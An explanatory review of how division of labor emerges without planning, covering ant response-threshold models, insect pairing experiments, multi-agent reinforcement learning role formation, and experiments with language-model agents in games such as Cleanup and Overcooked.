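No published experiment seems to compare lasting, self-chosen specialists with generalists at the same cost. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tested groups of identical agents on problems whose facts were split among the members. Each agent could read only one message but could transfer that allowance to another agent. Without assigned roles, agents running on a 27-billion-parameter model formed hubs, in which one member collected enough allowances to read everything. This raised accuracy by 18 percentage points.

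To account for token use, He and colleagues calculated how many independent agents could have run on the group's tokens. They then compared the group with a majority vote of those agents, and with the chance that at least one of them was right. When they described the hub organization in the prompt, groups beat even the second, harder benchmark with less than half the tokens. They call this comparison descriptive, but it suggests that the tokens used to work out roles offset much of the gain from having them.

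The researchers also made specialization useful by splitting the facts among the agents and limiting how much each agent could read. When every agent had the same information, the existing team methods they tested failed to beat a majority vote of independent agents at equal cost.

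## How much division of labor would simple ant-like rules produce?

A group can divide its work even if its members don't plan to, don't talk to each other and don't benefit from it. Biologists have simple models of how this happens in ant colonies. Such a model can serve as a null model for language-model agents, showing how much of a pattern would appear without the cause under study. If simulated villagers that only react to unmet needs would divide their work as much as the language-model agents did, the division of labor isn't evidence of negotiation or planning.

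### The response-threshold model

Eric Bonabeau, Guy Theraulaz and Jean-Louis Deneubourg published the standard version of this model in 1996. Each task has a level of unmet need $s$, such as the hunger of the larvae, and each worker has a threshold $\theta$ for each task. A free worker takes up the task with probability

$$P = \frac{s^n}{s^n + \theta^n}$$

The threshold is the level of need at which the worker takes up the task half the time. The exponent $n$ sets how sharply the probability rises around that level, and is often 2. With $n = 2$ and a need of 5, a worker with a threshold of 2 takes up the task with probability 25/29, or 0.86, and a worker with a threshold of 10 does so with probability 25/125, or 0.20.

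The need grows steadily and falls as individuals work:

$$s_{t+1} = s_t + \delta - \frac{\alpha W_t}{N}$$

Here $\delta$ is the growth per step, $W_t$ is the number of workers on the task, $N$ is the size of the group and $\alpha$ is the workers' efficiency.

Suppose worker A has a threshold of 2 and worker B a threshold of 10. The need grows by 1 per step, and a worker removes 2 units in each step it works. In the full model, a worker continues until it quits at random, but here both decide afresh at every step. A run could start like this:

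| Step | Need | A's probability | B's probability | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.01 | Neither works |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.04 | Neither works |
| 3 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.08 | A works |
| 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.04 | A works |
| 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.01 | Neither works |

Over a long run, A does about 90 percent of the work. B is just as good at the task, but A usually reduces the need before it gets high enough for B to respond. If A disappears, the need rises from about 2 to about 10, and B then works half the time. B's threshold hasn't changed, and B doesn't need to know that A is gone. Agents that take over a crashed agent's tasks could likewise be reacting only to the unfinished work.

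This version of the model doesn't explain why A and B have different thresholds. *Evolving division of labor in a response threshold model* (2023) notes that critics objected to the original model because it assumed specialization from the start by giving two classes of ants different thresholds. For a group of agents with the same base model and prompt, we need to explain how different thresholds would arise.

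### How identical workers become different

In *Response threshold reinforcement and division of labour in insect societies*, Theraulaz, Bonabeau and Deneubourg (1998) let the thresholds change with practice. In each unit of time, a worker's threshold for a task falls by $\xi$ if the worker does the task and rises by $\varphi$ if not.

Suppose two workers both start with a threshold of 5 and the need is also 5, so each takes up the task with probability 0.50. By chance, A works for three steps and B for none. If thresholds change by 1 per step, A's is now 2 and B's is 8. At the same level of need, A's probability is 0.86 and B's is 0.28. If A's work then reduces the need to 2, A's probability falls to 0.50 and B's to 0.06.

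The reinforced-choice model of memory has a similar feedback loop, but its two agents ended up in the same job half the time because neither affected the other. Here, workers affect each other through the shared need for each task. A worker that does a task makes the others less likely to start it, and the need for a neglected task grows until somebody does it.

In one simulation, Theraulaz and colleagues gave five identical workers two tasks, with all thresholds at 500 on a scale from 1 to 1,000. A small random term, representing slight differences in local conditions, made the workers' behavior diverge. Three workers specialized in the first task, spending about 55 percent of their time on it and 5 percent on the second. The other two spent about 80 percent of their time on the second task and 5 percent on the first. The mutual information between worker and task is about 0.63 bits, out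 of a maximum of 1 bit for two equally common tasks. By this measure, identical workers that can't communicate or plan can produce more than half of a perfect division of labor.

The amount of division of labor depends heavily on how quickly workers forget. In colonies of 100 workers, where the learning rate $\xi$ and the forgetting rate $\varphi$ added up to 11, no specialists appeared when $\varphi$ was above 2. Theraulaz and colleagues count a worker as a specialist in a task if its threshold for that task is below 100, so one worker can be a specialist in both tasks.

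### Removing specialists and enlarging the group

In both versions of the model, others step in when a specialist disappears. When the specialist returns, fixed thresholds restore the old division of labor, but if thresholds change, the replacements may have become specialists themselves.

Theraulaz and colleagues simulated a colony of 100 workers and removed the 50 that specialized in one task. The other workers began to take over when the absence lasted more than 1,700 time units. If it lasted more than 3,700, they tended to keep the task after the original specialists returned. Researchers could run the same test on language-model agents by pausing the village guard for different lengths of time. The results would fit the ant model if replacements kept guarding only after long absences, but not if they handed the job back when the guard asked for it.

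The model with changing thresholds also predicts more specialization in larger groups. *Emergent Polyethism as a Consequence of Increased Colony Size in Insect Societies* (Gautrais, Theraulaz and colleagues, 2002) simulated colonies of up to 1,000 workers with two tasks. When the tasks required half of the colony's capacity, specialists appeared only in colonies of more than about 30. When the tasks required a fifth, almost all workers remained generalists at nearly every colony size. In a small colony, the need for one task can stay well above the need for the other long enough that specialists leave their usual task and forget it.

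The figure of 30 isn't a general minimum. Theraulaz and colleagues got specialists with only five workers, but their workers learned ten times as fast as they forgot and were busy about 70 percent of the time. Workers in the larger simulations learned only slightly faster than they forgot. Gautrais and colleagues acknowledge that the critical size also depends somewhat on the starting conditions. The model can't predict whether a village of 30 agents is large enough for specialists to emerge without estimates of how quickly those agents form and lose habits.

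### Tests on ants and bees

A strong test of the model is to put solitary animals together, because they have had no chance to evolve a division of labor. Fewell and Page (1999) did this in *The emergence of division of labour in forced associations*, using queens of the harvester ant *Pogonomyrmex barbatus*, which normally dig their nests alone.

Fewell and Page first watched 18 queens dig alone for 22 hours, during which each queen made between 4 and 109 digging trips. They then paired frequent diggers with less frequent ones. In eight of the nine pairs, the queen that had dug more when alone also dug significantly more in the pair, and the ninth pair showed the same tendency. If solitary digging were unrelated to digging in pairs, all nine pairs would show this pattern in only one of 512 experiments on average. The frequent diggers kept digging at about the same rate as when alone, while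 their partners dug less than they had alone. The model predicts this when one worker satisfies the need before the other responds.

Other queens changed partners after their first pairing. One queen dug significantly more than the other in 15 of the 17 new pairs where both had previously done most of the digging, and in all 17 where both had previously dug less than their partners. A queen's role therefore depended on her partner as well as on her own tendencies. The significance test may exaggerate these splits because it treats each trip as independent, but that wouldn't explain why solitary behavior predicted who would dig.

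The division of labor didn't help the queens that dug more. In each of 16 pairs from two of the experiments, only one queen survived, and in 14 of those pairs the survivor had dug less than the other queen. A division of labor can evidently appear without benefiting everyone in the group, so finding one among language-model agents doesn't show that they organized themselves to perform better.

Solitary bees also divide work when paired, but their behavior doesn't fit the idea that practice lowers thresholds. Jeanson and colleagues (2008), in *Division of labour and socially induced changes in response thresholds*, put bees of a normally solitary species in pairs, and one bee dug while the other guarded the entrance. After being paired, bees dug more on their own than they had before. If practice had lowered their thresholds, the bees that dug most in the pairs should have increased their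 digging more than the others, but they didn't. Being paired seems to have changed both bees' thresholds.

The prediction about group size also has some support. In *Increased group size promotes task specialization in a normally solitary halictine bee* (2013), bees of the same species specialized more in groups of four than in pairs. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Division of labour in colony defence in a clonal ant* that nearly identical clonal raider ants divided colony defense more in larger colonies, and think differences in thresholds are the likely cause.

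Removal experiments are harder to interpret than the model suggests. In one ant species, large workers take much more care of the brood when small workers are absent, and less when the small workers return. The large workers could be responding to rising need. But Wilson, in *Between-caste aversion as a basis for division of labor*, found that they actively avoid small workers near the brood, so they may step in because the small workers are gone. With agents, researchers could separate these explanations by removing the guard while the game's code secretly kept the village safe. If another agent still took up guarding, it would be reacting to the guard's absence rather than to an unmet need.

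### Where thresholds alone fail

*Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor* (Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues, 2021) tested the model in 120 colonies of clonal raider ants. These ants reproduce asexually, so the researchers could control the workers' genes, age and body type. Some colonies had one type of worker, and others had an equal mix of two. Webcams recorded how far each ant ranged from its usual position, as a measure of how much it worked outside the nest.

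The simplest version of the model, in which the types differ only in their average thresholds, makes three predictions. Mixed colonies should divide their labor more than uniform ones. The average ant should do the same amount of each task in every colony, because every colony has the same needs. And two types should differ more in behavior when they live together than when they live apart.

None of the predictions held consistently. Colonies of young workers stayed closer to the nest than colonies of old workers, and colonies of one genotype also behaved differently from colonies of another. Mixing body types made the ants' behavior differ more, as predicted, but mixing ages had no detectable effect and mixing genotypes made the ants behave more alike. Mixed colonies divided labor more when the ants differed in age or body type, but not reliably when they differed in genotype.

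Ulrich and colleagues could reproduce all these patterns by letting workers also differ in efficiency and larvae differ in how much care they demand. In one simulation, one type of ant was 2.25 times as efficient as the other. A colony of only efficient ants needed to spend about 13 percent of its time on a task, compared with 30 percent for a colony of only inefficient ants. In a mixed colony, both types faced the same level of need. When their thresholds were about equal, both spent about 18 percent of their time on the task, although neither had copied the other.

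This is only a possible explanation, because Ulrich and colleagues didn't measure the ants' thresholds or efficiency directly. But agents with different base models could converge in the same way, since a strong model may finish a task in fewer steps than a weak one. Agents that behave more alike in a mixed group aren't necessarily imitating each other.

### Fitting the model to agents' logs

To apply the model to language-model agents, researchers need a log of what each agent did and how much work was waiting when it decided. In a Minecraft village, the need for farming might be a score that rises as the number of days of food left falls. They should choose these measures before looking at the results, because otherwise they could explain any action by inventing a need for it.

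Estimating the thresholds is fairly easy, because the equation for $P$ can be rewritten as

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = n\ln s - n\ln\theta$$

This is an ordinary logistic regression, in which the odds of taking up a task depend on the logarithm of the need. The slope gives $n$, and each agent's intercept gives its threshold. An agent that takes up guarding half the time when the need is 8 has a threshold of 8.

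This works only if the need varies enough. In the example with two workers, A keeps the need so low that B rarely works, which leaves little data on B's threshold. Testing each agent alone, as Fewell and Page did with the queens, solves this problem. It also avoids a circular argument, since thresholds fitted to a group's log will largely reproduce the division of labor already recorded in it.

Researchers can then simulate the group many times under different assumptions and compare the results with what the real agents did:

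| Simulated agents | What it means if they divide labor as much as the real ones |
|---|---|
| Same fixed thresholds for everyone | Reacting to needs and chance are enough |
| Thresholds measured when each agent was alone | The agents already differed before they met |
| Same starting thresholds, which change with practice | Chance and habit are enough |

The comparison should use more than one measure. Yamanaka, Shiraishi and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of mathematical models of response threshold through statistical characterisation*, radio-tagged every worker in five ant colonies and examined both how unequally the ants shared the foraging and how well the ranking of foragers persisted. The simulated agents should also start in the same places as the real ones, because Duarte and colleagues describe a model in which the location of tasks produced short-term specialization without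 any thresholds.

If the real agents divide their labor more than all three kinds of simulated agents, something else must contribute. Negotiation would change the agents' behavior even when the level of need stayed the same. For example, researchers could add a regression term for whether another agent has just announced that it will guard. If the others then become less likely to guard although the village is no safer, they are responding to the message.

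Planning ahead is even easier to detect. When the need for a task is 0, the model gives a probability of 0 that an agent will do it, whatever the agent's threshold, so it can't explain an agent that builds a fence before any threat exists.

How agents change jobs can also reveal memory or communication. Su and Wein (2020), in *Lower Bounds for Dynamic Distributed Task Allocation*, study agents that see all current needs but can't remember or communicate. Suppose two agents do jobs 1 and 2. The needs then shift to jobs 1 and 3, to jobs 2 and 3, and back to jobs 1 and 2. If only one agent moves each time, the two have traded jobs by the end. But agents that react only to current needs must return to their original jobs, so both have to move in at least one of the shifts. With at least three agents and five jobs, some shifts require three agents to move, even though only one unit of work has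 moved to a different job. Agents that can communicate can always agree that only one of them will move.

### Where language-model agents don't fit

Most language-model agents can read a plan and ant-like workers can't, so a fairer null model might include a little communication. In *Stochastic spatial model for the division of labor in social insects* (Arcuri and Lanchier, 2016), each worker usually looks at one random neighbor and does the task that neighbor isn't doing. Groups covered two tasks more evenly when each worker could see only two neighbors than when it could see everyone. This result is about how well the group covers its tasks, not whether individuals specialize, but it shows that even very simple communication can affect how a group allocates its work.

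Agents can also foresee needs, and many of their tasks don't recur the way feeding larvae does. Once an agent has written the story for an event, nobody needs to write it again. The model suits farming and guarding better than a fundraising campaign with many one-off jobs.

Agents may also reproduce a division of labor that they recognize from their training data. To test this, researchers could give the tasks invented names and keep everything else the same. If the agents then divided their work much less, their knowledge of farmers and guards would be part of the explanation.

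Finally, the model assumes that workers make independent random choices. If two workers with a threshold of 2 face a need of 2, exactly one takes up the task half the time, but two identical agents at temperature 0 would both take it or both leave it. Language-model agents could therefore divide their labor less than simulated ants do, despite being far more capable. That would suggest that their choices are too similar. Comparing the agents with a baseline of zero division of labor would not reveal this shortfall.

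### Ant-inspired experiments with language models

A brief search found no study that fits a response-threshold model to the actions of language-model agents. Researchers have used threshold models with other artificial agents. For example, *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (Halmes, 2013) adapted one to simulate how a group of abstract problem-solvers should distribute itself over several problems. That work came years before agents like those in *Project Sid*.

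Experiments that combine language models with ideas from ant colonies have mostly studied forms of coordination other than division of labor. In *Multi-Agent Systems Powered by Large Language Models* (Jimenez-Romero, Yegenoglu and Blum, 2025), GPT-4o controlled simulated ants that searched for food. The prompt gave explicit rules, such as when to follow a chemical trail. The ants all had the same job, and they couldn't develop habits because they had no memory and the model ran at temperature 0.

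In *Waggle*, Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to follow one local rule that every agent in a group shares. Each agent sees its own information and messages from its neighbors, but no names, roles or group size. It decides what to do, what to tell its neighbors and whether to change its current commitment. In a test where 64 agents had to combine private pieces of data, Waggle succeeded 58.2 percent of the time, compared with about 15 percent for groups that followed fixed rules or only exchanged short-lived messages.

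Zou and colleagues also prove that these agents face the symmetry problem when they act deterministically. They measured group performance, but not whether individual agents kept doing the same part of the work.

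## How do roles arise when agents are trained together?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, practice can change everything an agent does, whereas a simulated ant that practices a task changes only its threshold. Several agents act in a shared world and receive rewards, and training adjusts their parameters to make the choices that led to more reward more likely. An agent's parameters define its policy, which gives the probability of each action based on what the agent sees. Training can therefore build a role into an agent's parameters. This could not happen in *Project Sid* or the AI Village, where the agents' parameters were frozen.

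Many of these studies use Cleanup, a game with a polluted river and an orchard. Apples regrow more slowly as waste builds up in the river, and stop growing above a certain level (*Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, 2021). Cleaning brings no direct reward, and the river is some distance from the orchard, so an agent that cleans misses out on apples. Waste keeps appearing, so some agent has to keep cleaning.

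### How a small difference grows

A simplified version has two agents that each clean or eat in every round. The team earns a point if one cleans and the other eats. If A cleans with probability $a$ and B with probability $b$, the average reward is

$$R = a(1-b) + b(1-a)$$

Suppose two agents, A and B, earn a point for their team only when one cleans and the other eats. If both clean half the time, neither can improve the result by changing alone. But if A happens to clean 51 percent of the time and B 49 percent, the team earns a point 51 percent of the time when B eats and only 49 percent of the time when B cleans. Training therefore moves B toward eating, which makes cleaning more worthwhile for A.

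If each agent adjusts its probability in proportion to this advantage, with a learning rate of 0.1, the gap between their probabilities grows by 20 percent per round. It starts at 2 percentage points and becomes a complete split after 22 rounds.

This depends on a shared reward. In the simplified game, if only the eater got the point, cleaning would never earn any reward, and both agents would drift toward eating until nobody cleaned. In the real game, an agent can clean first and eat later, but learners can still fail to learn to clean. In *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations* (2023), pairs trained with two of the methods hardly cleaned at all, so no apples grew. Pairs trained with two other methods settled into a cleaner and an eater. One of the latter methods came from *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), where agents could reward each other. There,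 one agent picked apples and rewarded the other for cleaning, while ordinary learners competed for apples.

### Shared parameters and added diversity

Researchers often train all agents with one set of parameters. *Celebrating Diversity in Shared Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that they do this because there are fewer parameters to learn and each agent's experience helps train the others. But agents with the same parameters tend to act alike when they see similar things.

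In the simplified game, sharing parameters forces $a$ and $b$ to equal the same value $p$, so the reward is $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 1/2. Two copies of a language model that choose between two jobs at the same moment face the same limit. Training can't raise the reward above it, because the updates that push one agent toward cleaning and the other toward eating change the same parameters and cancel out.

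*Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that a single shared network can learn the best policy for each agent, even if those policies differ, as long as its input identifies the agent. Other researchers changed the network or the training objective to make agents behave differently.

*ROMA* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2020) gave each agent a role variable, a short list of numbers drawn from a distribution that depended on what the agent saw. A second network turned the role into the parameters of the agent's policy, so agents with similar roles could still learn together. *ROMA* also added two terms to the training objective. One favored roles that were recognizable from an agent's behavior over time, and the other favored pairs of agents that either had similar roles or behaved differently.

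They tested this in battles from the video game StarCraft II. In a team of ten identical soldiers, roles first depended on position and later on health, with the healthiest soldiers moving forward to draw fire. On a map with three types of unit, the healer's role separated first, and the team began to win. The roles of the two types of fighter separated later, and the team won more often. Without the two added terms, the method never won on that map.

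The roles in *ROMA* mostly reflected visible differences between agents. On the map with three types of unit, a learned measure of how differently two agents behaved averaged 0.96 for agents of different types and 0.08 for agents of the same type. *ROMA* therefore shows that training can give agents roles based on their circumstances, but it is weaker evidence that identical agents develop lasting roles.

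Later methods gave designers more control over how much agents differ. *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines a shared policy with a separate adjustment for each agent, then scales the adjustments to produce a chosen amount of diversity. How much diversity is useful depends on the task. *Policy Diagnosis via Measuring Role Diversity in Cooperative Multi-agent RL* (2022) found that separate parameters for each agent worked better when a task required very different roles, and shared parameters worked better when the roles were similar.

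Researchers now apply these ideas to language models by training adapters, small sets of extra parameters attached to a frozen base model. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), one agent searched for information and another wrote the answer. A shared adapter did slightly better early in training, but separate adapters overtook it as the two agents' work diverged.

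In *NeuroMAS* (2026), Lu, Fang and colleagues arranged agents in layers and told each one its position but not its role. Each agent had its own adapter, and all received the same reward for the final answer. Lu and colleagues argue that agents can specialize in this set-up because each position receives different messages. In *n-Musketeers* (2026), reward training alone shifted a system from using several frozen models equally to relying on some more than others. On easier tasks, the additional models could interfere.

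### Three eaters, three cleaners and one that stayed put

In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) trained language models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters to play Cleanup in teams of seven. Without training, the models scored nothing. One untrained model fired the cleaning beam in 95.8 percent of its decisions, even when it faced away from the dirt or saw none.

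Mao and Perrault therefore let agents choose from a menu of short tasks, such as eating a particular apple or cleaning a particular patch of dirt, and ordinary code computed the moves. The menu defined the available jobs, much as the location notes did in *Project Sid*, but didn't assign them to particular agents.

In each round of training, the team played four episodes. Suppose it collected 10, 20, 30 and 40 apples in them. Training would make the agents' choices in the two better episodes more likely and those in the two worse episodes less likely. If agent 0 mostly cleaned and agent 1 mostly ate in the best episode, agent 0's adapter would move toward cleaning and agent 1's toward eating, even though both received the same score. The agents initially differed because their adapters had random starting values and their choices were sampled at random.

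Mao and Perrault also tested a single shared adapter, and separate adapters whose agents wrote out their actions instead of choosing from the menu:

| Version | Cleanup (apples) | Overcooked (deliveries) | Commons Harvest (apples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, menu | 0.00 | 0.20 | 76.63 |
| One shared adapter, menu | 0.10 | 2.25 | 90.44 |
| Separate adapters, written actions | 59.70 | 0.00 | 91.74 |
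| Separate adapters, menu | 93.25 | 6.80 | 95.68 |

In Commons Harvest, every agent can follow the same policy of eating without exhausting the trees, and the shared adapter did nearly as well as separate ones. It failed in Cleanup, where the team needs both cleaners and eaters. During training it occasionally collected about 55 apples, but then lost the ability. The prompts that Mao and Perrault publish include each agent's number, so the shared adapter could in principle have learned a different policy for each agent, but that information evidently wasn't enough.

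Separate parameters weren't enough to produce roles either. When agents wrote out their actions, all seven ate apples, and the agent that ate the most changed from episode to episode. Each comparison used only one training run per version.

With separate adapters and the menu, three agents became eaters and collected about 57 to 60 apples each, while three others cleaned and collected none. Mao and Perrault call the seventh a helper, but their map of its movements shows only that it hardly moved. The eaters' counts total at least 171 apples, nearly twice the team's average of 93, so the counts can't be per-episode averages from the same evaluation.

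Mao and Perrault checked the roles in only one training run. They trained teams five times on each of four base models, and every model learned to collect apples. But for three of the models, the standard deviation across runs was between 39 and 51 apples, and it's unknown whether the weaker teams also split into cleaners and eaters.

The training method may explain the seventh agent's behavior. All agents get the same credit for a good episode, so if one stands still while the others do well, training makes that agent more likely to stand still again.

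### Running each agent alone

Something similar may have happened in Overcooked. In Mao and Perrault's kitchen, each of two cooks could reach everything needed to make soup, and the trained pair delivered 6.80 soups per episode. One cook chose to load onions about 69 percent of the time and also handled the later steps. The other chose to wait 72 percent of the time, and the two never passed each other anything.

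Mao and Perrault ran each cook alone in the same kitchen to find out whether the cooks needed each other. One delivered 4 soups and the other delivered 2, so both had learned the whole job, and the team's high reward was not evidence of coordination. The cooks also had little reason to specialize, since each had the equipment to work independently.

However, the test suggests that the apparent idler was doing some useful work. If the second cook had contributed nothing, the first should have delivered nearly as many soups alone as the pair did together. It delivered 4 instead of 6.80, and the two cooks' solo results add up to 6. The share of choices spent waiting may exaggerate the second cook's idleness, because a wait can be much shorter than a trip to fetch an onion.

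In another kitchen, one cook had the ingredients and the other had the pots, so they had to pass onions across a counter. The trained pair delivered 7.57 soups together and none when either cook was run alone. No cook could have delivered a soup alone in that kitchen, whatever it had learned, so the evidence of cooperation is the team's deliveries rather than the solo failures.

The test would reveal more about roles if researchers recorded what an agent does alone as well as whether it succeeds. If a trained cleaner keeps cleaning when alone and never eats, its role is in its weights. If it starts eating once apples appear, its role in the team also depended on the other agents, as digging did among Fewell and Page's ant queens. Mao and Perrault report this test only for Overcooked.

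### Can competition alone produce specialists?

Agents can specialize without a shared goal. Li studied groups of eight simple learning programs that competed to predict things like cryptocurrency prices under changing conditions, such as rising or falling markets. In each round, every program picked one of five prediction methods, and only the program with the best result updated its beliefs.

Li gives an example of how chance starts the process. In the first round, the market is rising and two learners pick the same method. Random noise gives one a score of 0.97 and the other 0.88. The winner raises its estimate of how well the method works in rising markets from 0.50 to 0.67, and the other learns nothing. The winner is now more likely to use a good method in the next rising market, which makes it more likely to win again.

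Li's index measures how strongly a learner's stored preference concentrates on one condition. With competition alone, it averaged 0.329, well above the random baseline of about 0.13. With four conditions, 0.329 corresponds to a preference of about 70 percent for one and 10 percent for each of the others. When learners also got a bonus in their preferred condition, the index rose to 0.747.

Without the bonus, however, the stored preference only recorded the conditions in which a learner had won and didn't affect what it did. Every learner still made a prediction in every round, so the learners specialized in where they succeeded rather than in which tasks they took on. Li also acknowledges that the experiments lack a group that learns without winner-take-all competition, so they can't fully separate the effect of competition from the effect of having several learners.

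The specialized groups performed 26.5 percent better on average than groups in which everyone used the single best method. The specialized groups had the bonus, so competition alone didn't produce this gain. The baseline was also easy to beat because it couldn't change methods when conditions changed. A single learner that switched methods might have achieved much of the same improvement.

Davtyan and colleagues made a fairer comparison with a single generalist. Their four image-processing networks started out identical and learned to fill in hidden parts of images, such as faces, flowers and aerial photographs. In the decentralized versions, each network had its own router, a small program that chose which other network should handle an image. The chosen network trained on that image and got better at similar ones, so routers became more likely to send it more of them.

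Four networks specialized without a central router, reaching 0.93 on a specialization scale from 0 to 1. When networks handed images over entirely, the best network for each image scored 0.672 for reconstruction accuracy, compared with 0.653 for one generalist trained on everything. With images divided at random, the best network scored only 0.650, so having four networks didn't help unless they specialized.

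Specialists were worse outside their own area. In a version where networks could read each other's internal signals, a randomly chosen network scored 0.618 alone and 0.653 with help, matching the generalist's score. In 98 percent of cases, all the other networks' routers had learned to favor the network that was best at the image.

This division of labor depended on a penalty for uneven workloads, without which one network took over. Even with the penalty, one of the four networks was almost idle in the version where they handed images over.

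The three studies used different kinds of feedback to turn chance differences into specialties:

| Study | How an early difference grows | What stops everyone from doing the same job |
|---|---|---|
| Language models in Cleanup | Good team results reinforce each agent's own choices | The team needs clean water to get apples |
| Competing predictors | Only the winner learns | Only one learner can win each round |
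| Image networks | Networks train on the images they receive | A penalty for uneven workloads |

### What carries over to frozen agents

Copies of one frozen language model are similar to trained agents that share all their parameters. The copies' names, notes and observations have to make them behave differently, as separate adapters did for the agents in Cleanup.

Frozen agents, however, can choose a sensible job before trying any, because language models have already learned that farms need farmers. This knowledge doesn't guarantee competent play, as Mao and Perrault found with untrained models, but larger models can do much better.

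In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on a harder version of Cleanup without training them. Five copies of a model played five trials on the same map. The agents couldn't talk to each other, but each kept its own notes and a record of what it had learned about the cleaning tools. Each agent was rewarded only for the apples it ate.

For nearly every model, cleaning became concentrated among fewer agents over the five trials. This could mean that some agents specialized in cleaning or that others stopped doing their share, so Guo and colleagues also measured the total amount of cleaning. Teams running on Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 kept cleaning at a high level, and their rewards held steady or rose, which is consistent with specialization. Four other models cleaned less and earned less in later trials, which suggests free-riding. Each model had only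 three runs, and the measure of concentration doesn't show whether the same agents cleaned each time.

One published prompt shows how notes, rather than trained parameters, can hold an agent's role. An agent on GPT-6-Sol had eaten 10 apples in the first trial and 15 in the second without clearing any waste. The notes in its prompt listed which other agents treated dark, medium and light waste, and included an instruction to continue as an eater: "Let them clean while I harvest."

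The other agents in that run seem to have divided the cleaning into steps. In the second trial, the eater saw one agent turn dark waste into medium waste, another turn medium into light, and a third clear the light waste. Each tool worked on only some kinds of waste, and agents' records listed only the tools they had tried themselves, so early discoveries may have determined who did which step. Guo and colleagues counted only the final step when they measured how widely agents shared the cleaning. Some of the apparent concentration could therefore come from leaving out work on the earlier steps, though this wouldn't explain why total cleaning fell.

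Guo and colleagues also put five different models in one team. Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude one, but Claude earned far less than it had in the all-Claude team. With a shared reward, as in Mao and Perrault's experiment, Claude's cleaning would have counted as much as the other models' apple collecting.
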